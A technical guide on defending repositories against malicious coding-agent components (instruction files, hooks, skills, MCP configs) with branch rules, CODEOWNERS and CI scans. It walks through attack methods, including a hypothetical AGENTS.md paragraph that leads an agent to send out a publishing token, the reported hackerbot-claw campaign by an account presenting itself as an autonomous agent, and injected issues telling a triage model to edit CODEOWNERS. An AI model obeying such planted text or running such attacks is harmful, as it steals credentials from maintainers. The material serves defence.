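# Using CI checks and branch protection to stop prompt injection and credential theft in AI agent code

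## What agent components are and how a malicious one gets into a repository

Software projects usually control what enters their code with branch protection and continuous-integration (CI) checks. A hosting platform such as GitHub can block a proposed change until automated jobs have succeeded and the right people have approved it. Projects adopted these controls to catch bugs and careless edits, long before language models worked on their code. They can now also use them to protect the repository files from which coding agents take standing instructions, because anyone who can change those files can change what an agent does on other people's machines.

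A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read a repository (a project's files and their history), edit files and run commands. Examples are Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and Aider. According to the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit software security foundation, such agents in 2026 also install packages, use the network and push branches on their own, and many developers let them run with automatic approval. The agent then has the developer's full permissions and very little supervision. OWASP considers a hijacked agent as damaging as a compromised workstation.

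Text can hijack an agent because the model receives the user's request, the project's guidance, opened files and command output as text in one context, and has to work out which parts to act on. Developers train models to discount instructions found in documents or web pages. This training helps, but nothing in a model's design forces it to discount them. Issue reports, pull request comments, README files, changelogs and error messages can therefore steer an agent that reads them. A smaller group of files gives an attacker an easier route, because the agent program is designed to load or run them.

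### Which files count as agent components

An agent component is any file in a repository that changes what an agent does. It helps a reviewer to know whether the model reads the file, and may or may not follow it, or a program runs it automatically. Anthropic, the maker of Claude Code, says that hooks, which are commands the agent program runs at set moments, "always happen rather than relying on the LLM to choose to run them". Course notes from the University of Maryland make the same distinction among Claude Code's files, with the model selecting skills and subagents (helper agents with their own instructions) and the program triggering hooks.

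Most of the file paths below come from OWASP's list and Anthropic's documentation. Tool vendors often add and rename these files, so a project should check the list against the tools its developers use.

| Component | Typical paths | How it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | `CLAUDE.md`, `.claude/CLAUDE.md`, `.claude/rules/*.md` (Claude Code); `AGENTS.md` (several products); `.github/copilot-instructions.md` (GitHub Copilot); `.cursorrules`, `.cursor/rules/` (Cursor); `.windsurfrules` (Windsurf) | The model reads it |
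| Skill | `.claude/skills/<name>/SKILL.md` and the scripts beside it; `.claude/commands/*.md` (older form) | The model reads the text; scripts and some marked lines run as commands |
| Hook | `.claude/settings.json`, with scripts often in `.claude/hooks/` (Claude Code); `.opencode/plugins/` (OpenCode) | The agent program runs it |
| Tool-server configuration | `.mcp.json` (Claude Code, VS Code); `.vscode/mcp.json` (VS Code) | The agent program starts the server or connects to it |
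| Agent workflow | `.github/workflows/*.yml` | The hosting platform runs it, and it starts an agent |

Instruction files look harmless because they are plain text. At the start of each session, Claude Code reads any `CLAUDE.md` in the folder where the session starts and in every folder above it. It reads one in a subfolder when it first works on a file there. Anthropic calls the content context rather than enforced configuration, so the model can fail to follow either an attacker's sentence or a maintainer's defensive rule in the same file.

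Anyone guarding these files by name also has to account for imports and new files. A `CLAUDE.md` can import other files by path, through as many as four steps, so one added line can turn an ordinary design document into standing instructions for the agent. Claude Code asks for approval only if the imported file is outside the working directory. Adding a file can do as much as editing one, because by default Claude Code reads `AGENTS.md` only where it finds no `CLAUDE.md`. A pull request that adds a `CLAUDE.md` to a project with only an `AGENTS.md` therefore adds new instructions and disables the existing ones. Aider's `.aider.conf.yml`, which OWASP lists with the instruction files, is a settings file and deserves the same care.

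An attacker who adds a hook doesn't need to persuade a model of anything, because Claude Code can run the hook when a session opens, when the user sends a message, or before and after each use of a tool. A hook is usually a shell command, but it can also be a web request that sends the event's details to a URL. Anthropic says that hooks run with Claude Code's environment and, in *Claude Code power user customization*, that they have the user's permissions. The settings file, `.claude/settings.json`, often names only a script that holds the commands. Someone can change the hook by editing that script, so a rule that watches only the settings file will miss the change. Other products keep their hooks elsewhere; the OpenCode path in the table comes from the documentation of Trellis, a third-party add-on.

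Tool-server configuration can also cause code to run. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agent programs to outside tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers those tools. An entry in `.mcp.json` gives either the address of a remote server or a command that starts a local one. In an interactive session, Claude Code asks for approval before it uses a server that the repository defines. It cannot ask in the modes that automated jobs use, which are non-interactive runs, sessions built on Anthropic's developer kit and most cloud sessions. According to Anthropic, it loads the servers without approval in those modes.

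The security firm Adversa AI reported in May 2026 that four command-line agents (Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI) started servers defined in the project as soon as the developer accepted the general prompt to trust the folder. On CI machines, the agents started them without any keypress. However, Anthropic's current documentation describes a separate prompt for these servers. Such behaviour changes between versions, so a team should test it on the version it runs.

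A configuration file can send out a credential by itself, because an entry for a remote server can insert the value of an environment variable into the address or headers. Claude Code blanks a set of well-known credential variables there so that a project's `.mcp.json` cannot leak them, but it still expands other variables.

Skills fall on both sides of the line. A skill is a folder with a `SKILL.md` file and optional scripts, which the agent loads for a particular kind of task. By default the model sees the short description from the start and gets the full text once it or the user invokes the skill; a skill that only the user may invoke keeps its description out of the model's context as well. But Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* also sets out several ways in which a skill causes something to run:

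- The agent executes the bundled scripts, normally without reading their source into its context.
- Claude Code runs certain marked lines in `SKILL.md` as commands before the model sees the text, and puts the output in their place.
- A skill can declare hooks, which then stay active for the rest of the session.
- The field `allowed-tools` approves tools in advance for the turn in which somebody invokes the skill. It works even in a non-interactive run in a folder that the user has never trusted.

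A skill's name can also affect when it runs. Recent versions of Claude Code instruct the model to run a project skill called `verify` or `simplify` before each code commit, provided the model is allowed to invoke it. A reviewer who reads only the prose of a new skill may therefore miss much of what determines its behavior.

Much the same is true outside Claude Code. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that extensions, plugins, MCP servers, skills and hooks can all include code that runs on the user's machine, and VS Code applies its Workspace Trust setting to the two MCP files in the table. Snowflake's CoCo Desktop goes further, keeping hooks, tool servers, project skills and even `AGENTS.md` disabled until the user trusts the workspace.

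Trust prompts like these protect a developer who opens an unfamiliar repository for the first time, but they do much less for a project she already works on. According to Anthropic, Claude Code shows its trust dialog for a folder the user hasn't yet trusted and, outside the home directory, remembers the answer. If she later pulls in an update with a malicious component, it will be in a folder she has already approved. An established project therefore needs protection earlier, when the change enters the repository.

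### From prompt injection to a stolen credential

Prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it, written to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. A credential is a token, key or password that lets its holder act on a system, and credential theft means somebody else gets a copy. A coding agent tends to have access to many credentials. Some are in environment variables or local `.env` files. Anthropic notes that Claude Code also saves session transcripts unencrypted, so a password that a command once printed can remain on disk. On CI machines, the platform provides the job with a token for the repository and any other secrets specified in the workflow.

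A hypothetical example shows how prompt injection can lead to credential theft. A small open-source library keeps its build commands in `AGENTS.md`. A stranger proposes a change that corrects two spelling mistakes in the manual and adds a short paragraph to `AGENTS.md` under the heading "Diagnostics". Written like a project rule, the paragraph tells anyone who runs the tests to attach their environment settings to a report and send it to a certain address. A maintainer glances at the spelling fixes and merges the change. A week later, a colleague asks her agent to fix a failing test. The agent loads `AGENTS.md`, runs the tests and sends the report, which includes the token she uses to publish new versions of the library. The stranger can now publish versions too until she revokes the token, even if someone deletes the paragraph.

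Several things could have stopped this attack. The model might have recognised the paragraph as malicious. In Claude Code's manual mode, the program would have asked her before running a command that sends data over the network. In auto mode, a separate model would have judged the action first. Anthropic lists these safeguards but acknowledges that no system is completely immune. If the stranger had put the same command in a hook, it would have run when she opened the session, regardless of the model's judgement.

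An attacker may use an injected instruction to steal credentials, or to make the agent weaken a security setting or ignore a certain type of file from then on. Credential theft gets so much attention because stolen credentials keep working after the session ends, including in places the agent never touched.

### From fork to merge

Most public repositories accept proposed changes from people without write access. An outsider first makes a fork, a copy of the repository under their own account, where they can change any file. They then open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge their version into the base branch, usually the project's main branch. The platform shows how their version differs from the current files. An attacker who does this controls the request's title and description, the branch name, and the name and content of every file in the fork, any of which can carry an attack.

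The pull request triggers workflows, the automated jobs that the repository defines for such events. They build the code, run the tests, and perhaps scan the changed files. In a growing number of projects, they also start an agent that reviews the change and posts a comment. People then look at the change, and somebody merges it if it passes the merge gate, a check or approval required before merging. A failed check doesn't block the merge unless the branch settings make that check mandatory.

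Human review is weaker here than it seems. According to OWASP's guide, the most common failure in reviewing agents' work is to focus on the change described in the pull request and overlook the other files in it. The guide refers to lockfiles and CI settings, but the same habit would help an attacker hide four lines added to `AGENTS.md` beneath a long, useful bug fix.

A malicious change can also come from a trusted contributor. An attacker may have taken over the contributor's account, or an agent that has read a poisoned web page or issue may have edited its own instruction file, and the edit then appears in the contributor's pull request. OWASP therefore wants explicit approval for every change to these files, whoever proposes it, and review as strict as for changes to the CI pipeline.

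### Before the merge and after it

A malicious component can act at two different moments, and a project needs a separate defence for each.

After the merge, every developer who updates their copy of the repository receives the file, and so does every automated job that works from the main branch. Each later agent session loads it again, with whatever permissions that session has, until somebody notices. One careless approval therefore gives the attacker many attempts, on different machines and with different credentials. A good merge gate can prevent this by blocking the file before it reaches the main branch.

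The file can do harm before it is merged if something loads the proposed version. A workflow does this when it checks out the fork's files and then runs a script from them or starts an agent among them. If the job also holds the repository's secrets, an attacker can reach them just by opening a pull request. A reviewer also loads the proposed version when she fetches the branch and starts her agent there to help her read it. The agent treats the fork's instruction files as the project's own, and hooks may run too if she has already trusted the folder. Merge gates can't prevent either case because the harm happens before anyone tries to merge. A project that requires three approvals for every change to `CLAUDE.md` can still lose its tokens to a pull request it later rejects.

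A campaign in early 2026 attacked repositories entirely before merge. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, described how a GitHub account of that name, which presented itself as an autonomous agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, attacked seven public repositories between 21 February and 2 March. It opened more than a dozen pull requests and triggered workflows that handled them unsafely. From awesome-go, a widely read list of Go software, it stole a token that could write to the repository. From Trivy, a popular security scanner, it stole a stronger credential, which the attacker used to make the repository private and delete years of releases.

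Sharma's company, StepSecurity, sells protection for CI jobs, and his totals are inconsistent. He counts "at least 4" repositories in which the attacker's code ran, then "at least 6", and finally five compromised out of seven. His findings for each target are more useful because he cites workflow logs and other public traces. Three cases are confirmed (awesome-go, Trivy and akri, a cloud-computing project). Two more are likely, at Microsoft and DataDog, where he infers execution mainly from unexplained delays of over two minutes in the logs. At RustPython, a first command ran, but an encoding error caused the attack to fail. Five is a fair count if the likely cases are included, and six requires counting RustPython as well.

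In those six repositories, the attacker used scripts, build files, branch names and file names, which are the older weak points of CI. It targeted an agent through an instruction file only in the seventh, ambient-code/platform, where it replaced the project's `CLAUDE.md`. The review workflow loaded the replacement while the pull request was still open.

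## Setting branch rules so that unreviewed components cannot merge

Sharma could only infer that hackerbot-claw had run code at Datadog, which sells monitoring software. Datadog employees Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper have since confirmed it in *When an AI agent came knocking*. Their account is also the best evidence available of what branch rules do when an attacker already holds a working token.

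### What the rules stopped at Datadog

The repository was datadog-iac-scanner, which Datadog had recently made public. One of its workflows listed the documentation files that a pull request changed and pasted their names into a shell script. On 27 February 2026, the attacker opened a pull request with a file whose name was a command. The command ran 17 seconds later and failed. The attacker opened a second pull request 18 minutes after the first attempt, and this time the command worked. Two minutes later, the attacker had pushed a new branch and a commit to Datadog's repository. BewAIre, Datadog's model reviewer, had raised an alert about half a minute after the first pull request, but its alerts don't stop workflows. The maintainers merged a fix that afternoon.

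The job's token could write to the repository's contents and pull requests because the workflow had to update files, set labels and post comments. In a repository without branch rules, an attacker can use such a token to rewrite the main branch. Here the commit was harmless and the attacker got no further. Datadog's organisation-wide rules required a pull request for any change to a default branch and restricted who could write tags, which mark releases. A separate setting stopped workflows from creating or approving pull requests, so the attacker couldn't use the token to push to main, or to open a pull request and approve it. Hamsen and colleagues checked the audit logs and concluded that the main branch and tags were intact and that no critical secrets had been at risk.

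This is a company's report on its own defences, though Sharma's outside evidence supports its claim that the attacker's code ran. The rules did not prevent the break-in, and they left other branches open, which allowed the attacker to push a branch. With the same token, a more destructive attacker might have added a commit to a colleague's branch after reviewers had approved it. Requiring a pull request is therefore not enough on its own.

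### Choosing between rulesets and branch protection rules

GitHub has two forms of branch rules, branch protection rules and the newer rulesets, and a project can use both at once. Only one branch protection rule can apply to a branch at a time, and GitHub's *About protected branches* warns that it can be hard to tell which one applies when several match. By contrast, GitHub's *About rulesets* says that all rulesets matching a branch apply together, along with any branch protection rule, and GitHub enforces the strictest version of each requirement. If one rule requires two reviews and another requires three, the branch needs three.

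For a new setup, a ruleset is usually better than a branch protection rule. Anyone who can read the repository can see its active rulesets, so a contributor or auditor can check the protection without administrator access. On paid plans, an organisation can also apply one ruleset to many repositories, as Datadog did. Both are free for public repositories but require a paid plan for private ones. Hamsen and colleagues advise organisations to test new rulesets in "evaluate" mode before enforcing them.

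### The settings, in order

1. **Require a pull request before merging.** Without this rule, anyone with write access can push straight to main, and so can a stolen token or a misled agent. A changed `AGENTS.md` then reaches every developer before anybody has seen it. GitHub blocks force pushes (which overwrite a branch's history) by default in both forms, and a project should leave that block on. But a ruleset that requires a pull request requires only that somebody open one. It needs no approval unless the project asks for one.

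2. **Require approval from a code owner.** The project sets the number of required approvals to at least one, turns on the option for code-owner review, and names the owners of agent-component paths in a file called CODEOWNERS. If it writes the file but leaves the option off, GitHub asks the owners for a review and then accepts an approval from anyone with write access. A colleague who came to look at a bug fix can then approve the four extra lines in `AGENTS.md` as well.

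3. **Dismiss approvals when the change is altered.** GitHub records the difference between the two branches at the moment of approval. If that difference later changes, it withdraws the approval. Without this option, a contributor can get a spelling correction approved, add a malicious paragraph to the same pull request, and merge on the old approval, or wait for a maintainer to merge it. The option also covers the case of a stolen token that adds a commit to an approved branch. It costs the team some repeat reviews.

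4. **Require approval from someone other than the last person to push.** Authors can't approve their own pull requests on GitHub. A colleague who adds a commit to somebody else's pull request isn't its author, however, and could approve her own addition. This rule stops her. GitHub also offers it as a lighter alternative to dismissing approvals, but GitHub considers dismissal safer against hijacked pull requests. If a project uses only the lighter rule, an owner's approval of the old version can stay valid while some other reviewer approves the new lines. It is better to turn on both.

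5. **Require the scan.** Until the project makes the scan a required status check, a failure only puts a red cross beside a merge button that still works. The scan has to pass on the latest commit, so an earlier pass doesn't carry over. GitHub expects a required check to have completed successfully in the repository within the past seven days, which means running the scan once before requiring it.

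6. **Apply the rules to administrators.** Branch protection rules exempt administrators by default. The setting that removes the exemption is "Do not allow bypassing the above settings"; in a ruleset, the equivalent is an empty bypass list. Without it, an attacker who takes over an administrator's account can merge anything. So can the administrator's own agent, if it works with her login.

The required scan can also be made "strict", which means a branch must be up to date with main before it can merge. Suppose one pull request adds a line to `CLAUDE.md` that imports a design document, and another adds instructions to that document. Each may look harmless when scanned against an older version of main. Under the strict setting, whichever merges second must first include the other's changes, so the scanner checks both together.

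Administrators who can't bypass the branch rules can still edit or delete them, so merging an unreviewed component would take a deliberate configuration change instead of happening silently. An organisation-level ruleset offers more protection because administrators of a single repository don't control it.

Published examples need checking before anyone copies them. *7 Cool Things You Can Do with GitHub Rulesets*, a blog post by ghsioux with importable settings, includes a production-branch ruleset that requires three approvals, code-owner review and an approval after the last push. The ruleset also leaves stale approvals in force and lets repository administrators bypass every rule at any time. The bypass is there for emergencies, which is reasonable, but it exempts the accounts an attacker would most want. Teams protecting agent components should change both the stale-approval setting and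 the bypass setting.

### Tying file paths to reviewers

The owner requirement depends on an accurate list of paths. GitHub has three ways to enforce that list, which differ in where it is stored and what happens when a change matches it.

| | CODEOWNERS | Required reviewers | Push ruleset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the list is | A file in the repository | The ruleset's settings | The ruleset's settings |
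| What happens to a matching change | One owner must approve it | Each listed team must give its set number of approvals | GitHub refuses the push |
| Limits | File under 3 MB | 15 teams, 0 to 10 approvals each | 200 paths of up to 200 characters |
| Where it works | Public repositories on free plans; private ones on paid plans | Repositories that an organisation owns | Private and internal repositories on paid plans |

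CODEOWNERS is the natural choice for most projects because it works almost everywhere. Its main weakness is that a line with several owners requires approval from only one of them, as GitHub's *About code owners* explains. If a line names a security team and a documentation team, either can approve alone.

According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, the "Required reviewers" option in a ruleset's pull request rule lets a project require, for example, two approvals from its security team and one from its maintainers on the same files. A team set to zero approvals is notified of the change but can't block it. The list of reviewers is stored in the settings, so a pull request can't alter it. The option isn't available on repositories that belong to a personal account, since those have no teams.

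Push rulesets don't involve review. They apply to every push to every branch of the repository and all its forks, and only people on the bypass list can push a matching file. They can therefore keep a changed hook off a feature branch where a colleague might open it before review. However, if a ruleset covers `CLAUDE.md`, ordinary contributors can't propose improvements to it. Push rulesets therefore suit files that rarely change, such as the workflows that ghsioux's example blocks. They can't help public projects, which is where most pull requests from strangers arrive. GitHub's documentation is inconsistent about which plan includes them. The list of available rules lists Enterprise Cloud, while the general page on rulesets lists the cheaper Team plan.

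A sample CODEOWNERS file for a mixed set of agents could look like this, with the organisation and team names replaced:

```
# Default for ordinary code. Keep this line first.
*                      @example-org/developers

# Instruction and settings files, at any depth
AGENTS.md              @example-org/agent-reviewers
CLAUDE.md              @example-org/agent-reviewers
GEMINI.md              @example-org/agent-reviewers
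REVIEW.md              @example-org/agent-reviewers
.cursorrules           @example-org/agent-reviewers
.windsurfrules         @example-org/agent-reviewers
.aider.conf.yml        @example-org/agent-reviewers

# Rules, hooks, skills and commands, at any depth
.claude/               @example-org/agent-reviewers
.cursor/               @example-org/agent-reviewers
.opencode/             @example-org/agent-reviewers

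# Tool-server configuration
.mcp.json              @example-org/agent-reviewers
**/.vscode/mcp.json    @example-org/agent-reviewers

# Files that instruction files import or hooks run
/docs/agent-guide.md   @example-org/agent-reviewers
/tools/agent-hooks/    @example-org/agent-reviewers

# Workflows, Copilot files and CODEOWNERS itself. Keep this last.
/.github/              @example-org/agent-reviewers
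```

A name without a leading slash, such as `CLAUDE.md`, matches in every folder, so it covers nested instruction files. A path with a slash in the middle matches only from the top of the repository unless it begins with `**/`, which is why the VS Code entry is written differently. The two paths under "Files that instruction files import" are placeholders, and each project has to find its own by reading its imports and hook settings.

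The order of lines in this file matters because the last line that matches a path sets its owner. If someone later adds `*.md @example-org/docs` at the bottom, the documentation team becomes the sole owner of every `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md`. The mistake is easy to miss because the earlier lines are still there. Similarly, a line for `/packages/` placed after the agent lines changes the owner of the instruction files in that directory. If the last matching line has a path but no owner, the matching files have no owner, and anyone with write access can approve changes to them.

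Mistakes in CODEOWNERS tend to weaken protection without blocking anything. GitHub skips any line with invalid syntax, and it assigns no owner if the named person or team doesn't exist or lacks explicit write access to the repository. Someone who renames a team can therefore disable the review requirement by accident. GitHub highlights syntax errors when someone views the file on its site and also lists them through its API, so a scheduled job could check for them.

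Differences in capitalization can also leave a file without an owner. GitHub treats `CLAUDE.md` and `claude.md` as different files, but many Macs treat them as the same one, so an agent there may load a file that no owner line covers. CODEOWNERS doesn't support character ranges that would match both spellings. A project can add lines for the likely variants, or make its scan reject any file whose name differs from a known component's only in capitalization.

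GitHub reads CODEOWNERS from the base branch, so a stranger can't remove a file's owners in the same pull request that changes the file. They could still do it in two steps by first getting an innocent-looking edit to CODEOWNERS merged, so CODEOWNERS needs an owner too. It should also be in the `.github` folder, because GitHub looks there first, then in the repository root, then in `docs`, and uses the first file it finds. If a project keeps its file in `docs`, someone could override it by adding one in `.github`.

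An attacker has already tried to change CODEOWNERS through an agent. About two hours after the first pull request to datadog-iac-scanner, hackerbot-claw opened two issues in datadog-agent, another Datadog repository, where a workflow used Claude to sort incoming reports. One issue contained instructions for the model to add a line to CODEOWNERS that made a made-up team the owner of every file. The model detected both injections and continued sorting. Hamsen and colleagues point out that the line couldn't have given the attacker any permissions, because the team didn't exist. Under GitHub's rules, though, merging it as the final line could have left the whole repository without code owners, because it matched every file and had no valid owner. GitHub might instead have skipped the line as malformed.

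### How a required scan can pass without scanning anything

GitHub accepts a required check for merging if its result is successful, skipped or neutral. A scan that never looked at a file can produce any of these results. GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* describes the details, which depend on what didn't run.

| What happened | What GitHub records | Can the pull request merge? |
|---|---|---|
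| A path filter, branch filter or commit message skipped the whole workflow | Pending | No |
| A condition skipped the scan job inside a workflow that ran | Success | Yes |
| The required job depends on another job, which failed | Skipped | Possibly |
| The scanner reported a neutral result | Neutral | Yes |
| Someone with write access set the status by hand | Whatever they set | Yes, unless the rule fixes the source |

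Teams often confuse the first two rows. A path filter starts a workflow only when certain files change. If the filter limits the scan to agent components, a pull request that touches none of them waits forever for a result. Moving the same test into a condition on the job removes the wait, because GitHub reports the skipped job as a success. However, if the condition contains a mistake or leaves out a new path, the check can pass without scanning an agent file that changed.

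Some teams instead avoid the waiting by adding a second workflow that runs on all the other paths and only reports success under the same name. Mergify's *Path filters are not a CI gate* calls this GitHub's documented answer and objects that it "wires a green light to nothing". Mergify sells merge automation, but the objection is sound, because the two workflows' path lists must match exactly, and a component missing from the first workflow's list gets a pass from the second workflow. GitHub's current troubleshooting page advises against requiring workflows that can be skipped. Its page on protected branches says job names should be unique across workflows because duplicates give ambiguous results.

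According to CircleCI's *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration*, the company had planned to report skipped jobs as successful but decided not to report them at all, partly so that nobody could bypass a required check by skipping it. A team that uses an outside CI service should therefore test what the service sends to GitHub for a skipped job.

The safest arrangement is to start the scan on every pull request, without filters, and let the scanner itself work out whether there is anything to examine. If the scan consists of several jobs, the required check should be a last job that runs whatever happened before it:

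```yaml
on:
  pull_request:
  merge_group:

jobs:
  scan:
    # the scanning steps go here

  component-scan-result:
    needs: [scan]
    if: ${{ always() }}
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - run: test "${{ needs.scan.result }}" = "success"
```

`always()` makes the last job run even if the scan failed, and the job's single step fails unless the scan succeeded, so a skipped or cancelled scan blocks the merge. The `merge_group` line is for projects that use GitHub's merge queue, which tests approved pull requests together before merging them. Without that line, the check never reports to the queue and the merge fails. A scanner should report failure, not a neutral result, when it crashes or can't read a file.

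Any person or program with write permission can set the state of any status check, so someone who stole a token with that permission could still mark the scan as passed. To prevent this, a project can choose which app must report the check when making it required. GitHub then blocks the merge if the status comes from anyone else.

Requiring a check to come from an expected source gives limited protection when the scan runs in GitHub Actions, because every workflow in the repository reports through the same app. A pull request can edit the scan's workflow, or add another workflow with a job of the same name, and the result will still come from the expected source. Code-owner approval for `.github/` catches such an edit if the owner reads it carefully. A separate scanning app that has its own identity and keeps its rules outside the repository avoids the problem.

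An organisation or enterprise can require a workflow through a ruleset. The organisation keeps the scan in its own repository, and GitHub runs that version on pull requests in other repositories. In ghsioux's example, which checks code style, the ruleset names the source repository, its main branch and the workflow file. A contributor to the target repository can't change any of these. GitHub always runs the workflow when a pull request is opened, updated or reopened, even if the workflow has path or branch filters. GitHub describes ignoring only the filters on the triggering event, so a condition on a job could presumably still skip the scan. It's best to have no such conditions.

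A required workflow stored in a public repository can run on any of the organisation's repositories, but one stored in a private repository can run only on private ones. The rule also blocks direct pushes, so it belongs on main and not on every branch. Because the workflow determines what can merge in the other repositories, its source repository needs at least as much protection as they have.

If the scanner can send its results to GitHub code scanning, a project can use a different rule that requires those results. This rule blocks the merge if the tool finds a problem above a chosen severity, hasn't finished its analysis, or isn't configured for the repository, so a missing scan doesn't count as a pass.

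Whichever method a team chooses, it should test the gate with two harmless pull requests from an account without administrator rights, because a gate that has only ever passed pull requests may not be running. The first changes a nested `CLAUDE.md` and should stay blocked until the file's owner approves it. The second contains text that the scanner is known to flag and should stay blocked even with every approval.

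### A project with one maintainer

These rules assume at least two people. A sole maintainer who requires an approval and removes every bypass can merge other people's changes but not her own, because she can't approve her own pull requests. If she keeps the administrator's exemption, the rules don't apply to her account, which her agent and anyone who steals her token would also use.

A maintainer who works alone can still get much of the benefit. If she requires a pull request and a passing scan, sets the number of required approvals to zero, and allows no bypass, every change to main must pass the scan and leaves a diff she can read. Strangers can't merge anything because they don't have write access. However, these rules can't stop someone who has her token from merging a malicious component that the scan misses.

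A second person narrows that gap for agent components. She could list a trusted friend with write access beside her in CODEOWNERS, where either owner's approval is enough. If the file covers only the agent paths and the general number of required approvals stays at zero, ordinary changes shouldn't need the friend's approval, though she should confirm this with a test. A component change made under her login, perhaps by a misled agent, would then need the friend's approval. Some of the gap remains, because an attacker who controls either owner's account could open a pull request from another account and approve it with the stolen one. Preventing that requires two approvals for every component change, and therefore a third person, since authors can't approve their own pull requests.

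### A change that an agent wrote for the person who approves it

A developer who asks an agent for a change and then approves the result is the only person involved. If a prompt injection in a web page has led the agent to edit its own instruction file, she may miss that edit because she is looking for the change she asked for.

GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that a developer who asked Copilot, GitHub's own agent, for work can approve the resulting pull request, but her approval doesn't count toward the required number, and another reviewer has to approve it. An older page, GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, says that someone who assigned Copilot to an issue can't approve the resulting pull request. Under either version, Copilot's work can't merge without a bypass in a repository with one maintainer and one required approval.

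By default, workflows don't run on Copilot's changes until someone with write access looks at the change and allows them to, as with outside contributors. Administrators have been able to turn this requirement off since March 2026, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). Allowing workflows to run is separate from approving the merge, and reviewers shouldn't treat one as the other.

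The rule covers only Copilot. When another agent runs on a developer's machine, it usually pushes with her login, so GitHub treats her as the author and rejects her approval. When an agent has its own account, GitHub treats the agent as the author and doesn't track who gave it the task, so the developer who did can approve the work. Requiring approval from someone other than the last pusher doesn't prevent this, because the agent pushed last. A project that uses such agents should require two approvals on agent-component paths, most easily through required reviewers, so that at least one comes from someone who didn't request the work.

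### Workflows and models that approve pull requests

Some repository settings let a workflow approve pull requests with the token GitHub gives it. An attacker could then write a workflow that approves their own change and merge it without anyone else's involvement, so requiring approval gives little protection. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) rates this configuration as high severity.

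In January 2022, GitHub added an organisation-level setting that can stop GitHub Actions from approving pull requests, and that May it extended the setting to cover creating them (GitHub, 2022). The setting is called "Allow GitHub Actions to create and approve pull requests" and is under Actions > General > Workflow permissions. OpenSSF describes the default as permissive, but this may no longer be true for newer organisations, so administrators should check the current value. Datadog had turned the permission off across its organisation before the hackerbot-claw attack. Requiring code-owner review adds some protection, because a named owner must then approve the pull request.

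Some projects have workflows that need to open pull requests, for example to update dependencies. The setting that lets workflows create pull requests also lets them approve pull requests, so a project can't use it to allow only creation. The project can instead leave the setting off and give the job that opens pull requests a separate app with narrow permissions.

Since September 2026 there has also been an official way for a model to approve. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) introduced a preview feature that lets Copilot's approval count toward the required number. It is off by default. Enterprises and organisations can forbid it, and repository administrators can limit it to certain file paths. New commits cancel the approval, as they would a person's under the settings above. (The older page on required reviews still states that Copilot's reviews never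 count.)

Agent components should be outside the permitted paths. When Copilot reviews a pull request, it reads the instruction files and skills from the proposed branch, not the base branch, according to GitHub's guide to code review. GitHub presents this as a convenience because developers can try out new instructions before merging them, but it also lets the author of a pull request include instructions for its reviewer. A team may accept that risk on ordinary code paths if a person also approves. For a change to `AGENTS.md`, only a person's approval should count, because Copilot would read the changed file as instructions.

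### Equivalents on GitLab

GitLab calls a pull request a merge request and has its own CODEOWNERS file. The GitLab 17.6 documentation explains how to create the file and view the owners of a path, and has a separate syntax reference. A file written for GitHub may not behave identically in GitLab, particularly where several lines match. The six settings above are a usable checklist for GitLab too. A team needs to check whether the protected branch requires owner approval, whether new commits cancel approvals, whether authors and committers can approve, and whether a pipeline (GitLab's term for a CI run) counts as passing if it is skipped. Some of these controls may depend on the paid tier, and the two test changes described earlier will show which ones are working.

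## Running the checks without exposing credentials

A required scan has to read files that strangers wrote. It runs on a CI machine called a runner, which may hold a repository token, keys to a cloud account or the password for publishing packages. If anything in the pull request runs as code, an attacker can steal those credentials before anyone reviews the change.

Code running in a CI job can reach more than the variables its own step receives. In May 2026, someone took over two popular GitHub actions, which are reusable steps that a workflow loads from another repository. The malicious version searched the memory of the runner's worker process for credentials, according to The Hacker News' *Popular GitHub Action Tags Redirected to Imposter Commit to Steal CI/CD Credentials* (2026). A project should therefore assume that any code running in a job can take everything the job holds.

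### How the trigger decides what a job can reach

Two GitHub workflow events, `pull_request` and `pull_request_target`, both fire when somebody opens or updates a pull request. They differ as follows when the pull request comes from a fork.

| | `pull_request` | `pull_request_target` |
|---|---|---|
| Whose workflow file runs | The proposed version, which the contributor can edit | The default branch's version |
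| Secrets | None | The repository's |
| Token | Read-only | The repository's own, often with write permission |
| Files the job checks out by default | The proposed change merged into the base branch | The default branch |

GitHub treats a `pull_request` run as entirely under the contributor's control. An attacker can rewrite the workflow file, and GitHub will run the rewritten version, but the run has no secrets to steal and its token can't change anything. The attacker can still make the scan report a pass, so the workflow needs the protection described in the previous section.

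With `pull_request_target`, the workflow file is trustworthy and the job has the repository's privileges. GitHub keeps this trigger for jobs such as coverage reports that need a private package registry. It is safe if the job handles only trusted files, as it does by default. However, the job then checks the default branch instead of the proposed change, so developers add a line that fetches the fork's version. If a later step runs anything from those files, the attacker's code has the job's full privileges. In *Safer pull_request_target defaults for GitHub Actions checkout*, GitHub (2026) calls this a "pwn request" and the root cause of multiple supply-chain incidents. Building or testing the fork's files, installing the packages they list, and calling a helper script stored among them all count as running them.

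Maintainers now need to correct a vulnerable `pull_request_target` workflow only on the default branch. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) explains that, since 8 December 2025, GitHub always takes the workflow file from that branch. Before then, GitHub used the file from the pull request's target branch, so an attacker could target an old branch that still had the vulnerable version, even after maintainers had corrected the main one.

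The `issue_comment` and `workflow_run` triggers carry the same danger because both run with the repository's privileges. The first starts a workflow when somebody comments on an issue or pull request, and the second starts a workflow when another one finishes. At akri, one of hackerbot-claw's targets, any GitHub user could comment `/version minor` on a pull request, and the workflow would then check out the fork and run its `version.sh`. The attacker added one line to that script and posted the comment.

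The `pull_request` trigger protects secrets only when the pull request comes from a fork. When someone pushes a branch to the repository itself and opens a pull request from it, GitHub trusts the run and makes secrets available to it. This also happens when an attacker uses a colleague's stolen account.

### Awesome-go and Trivy

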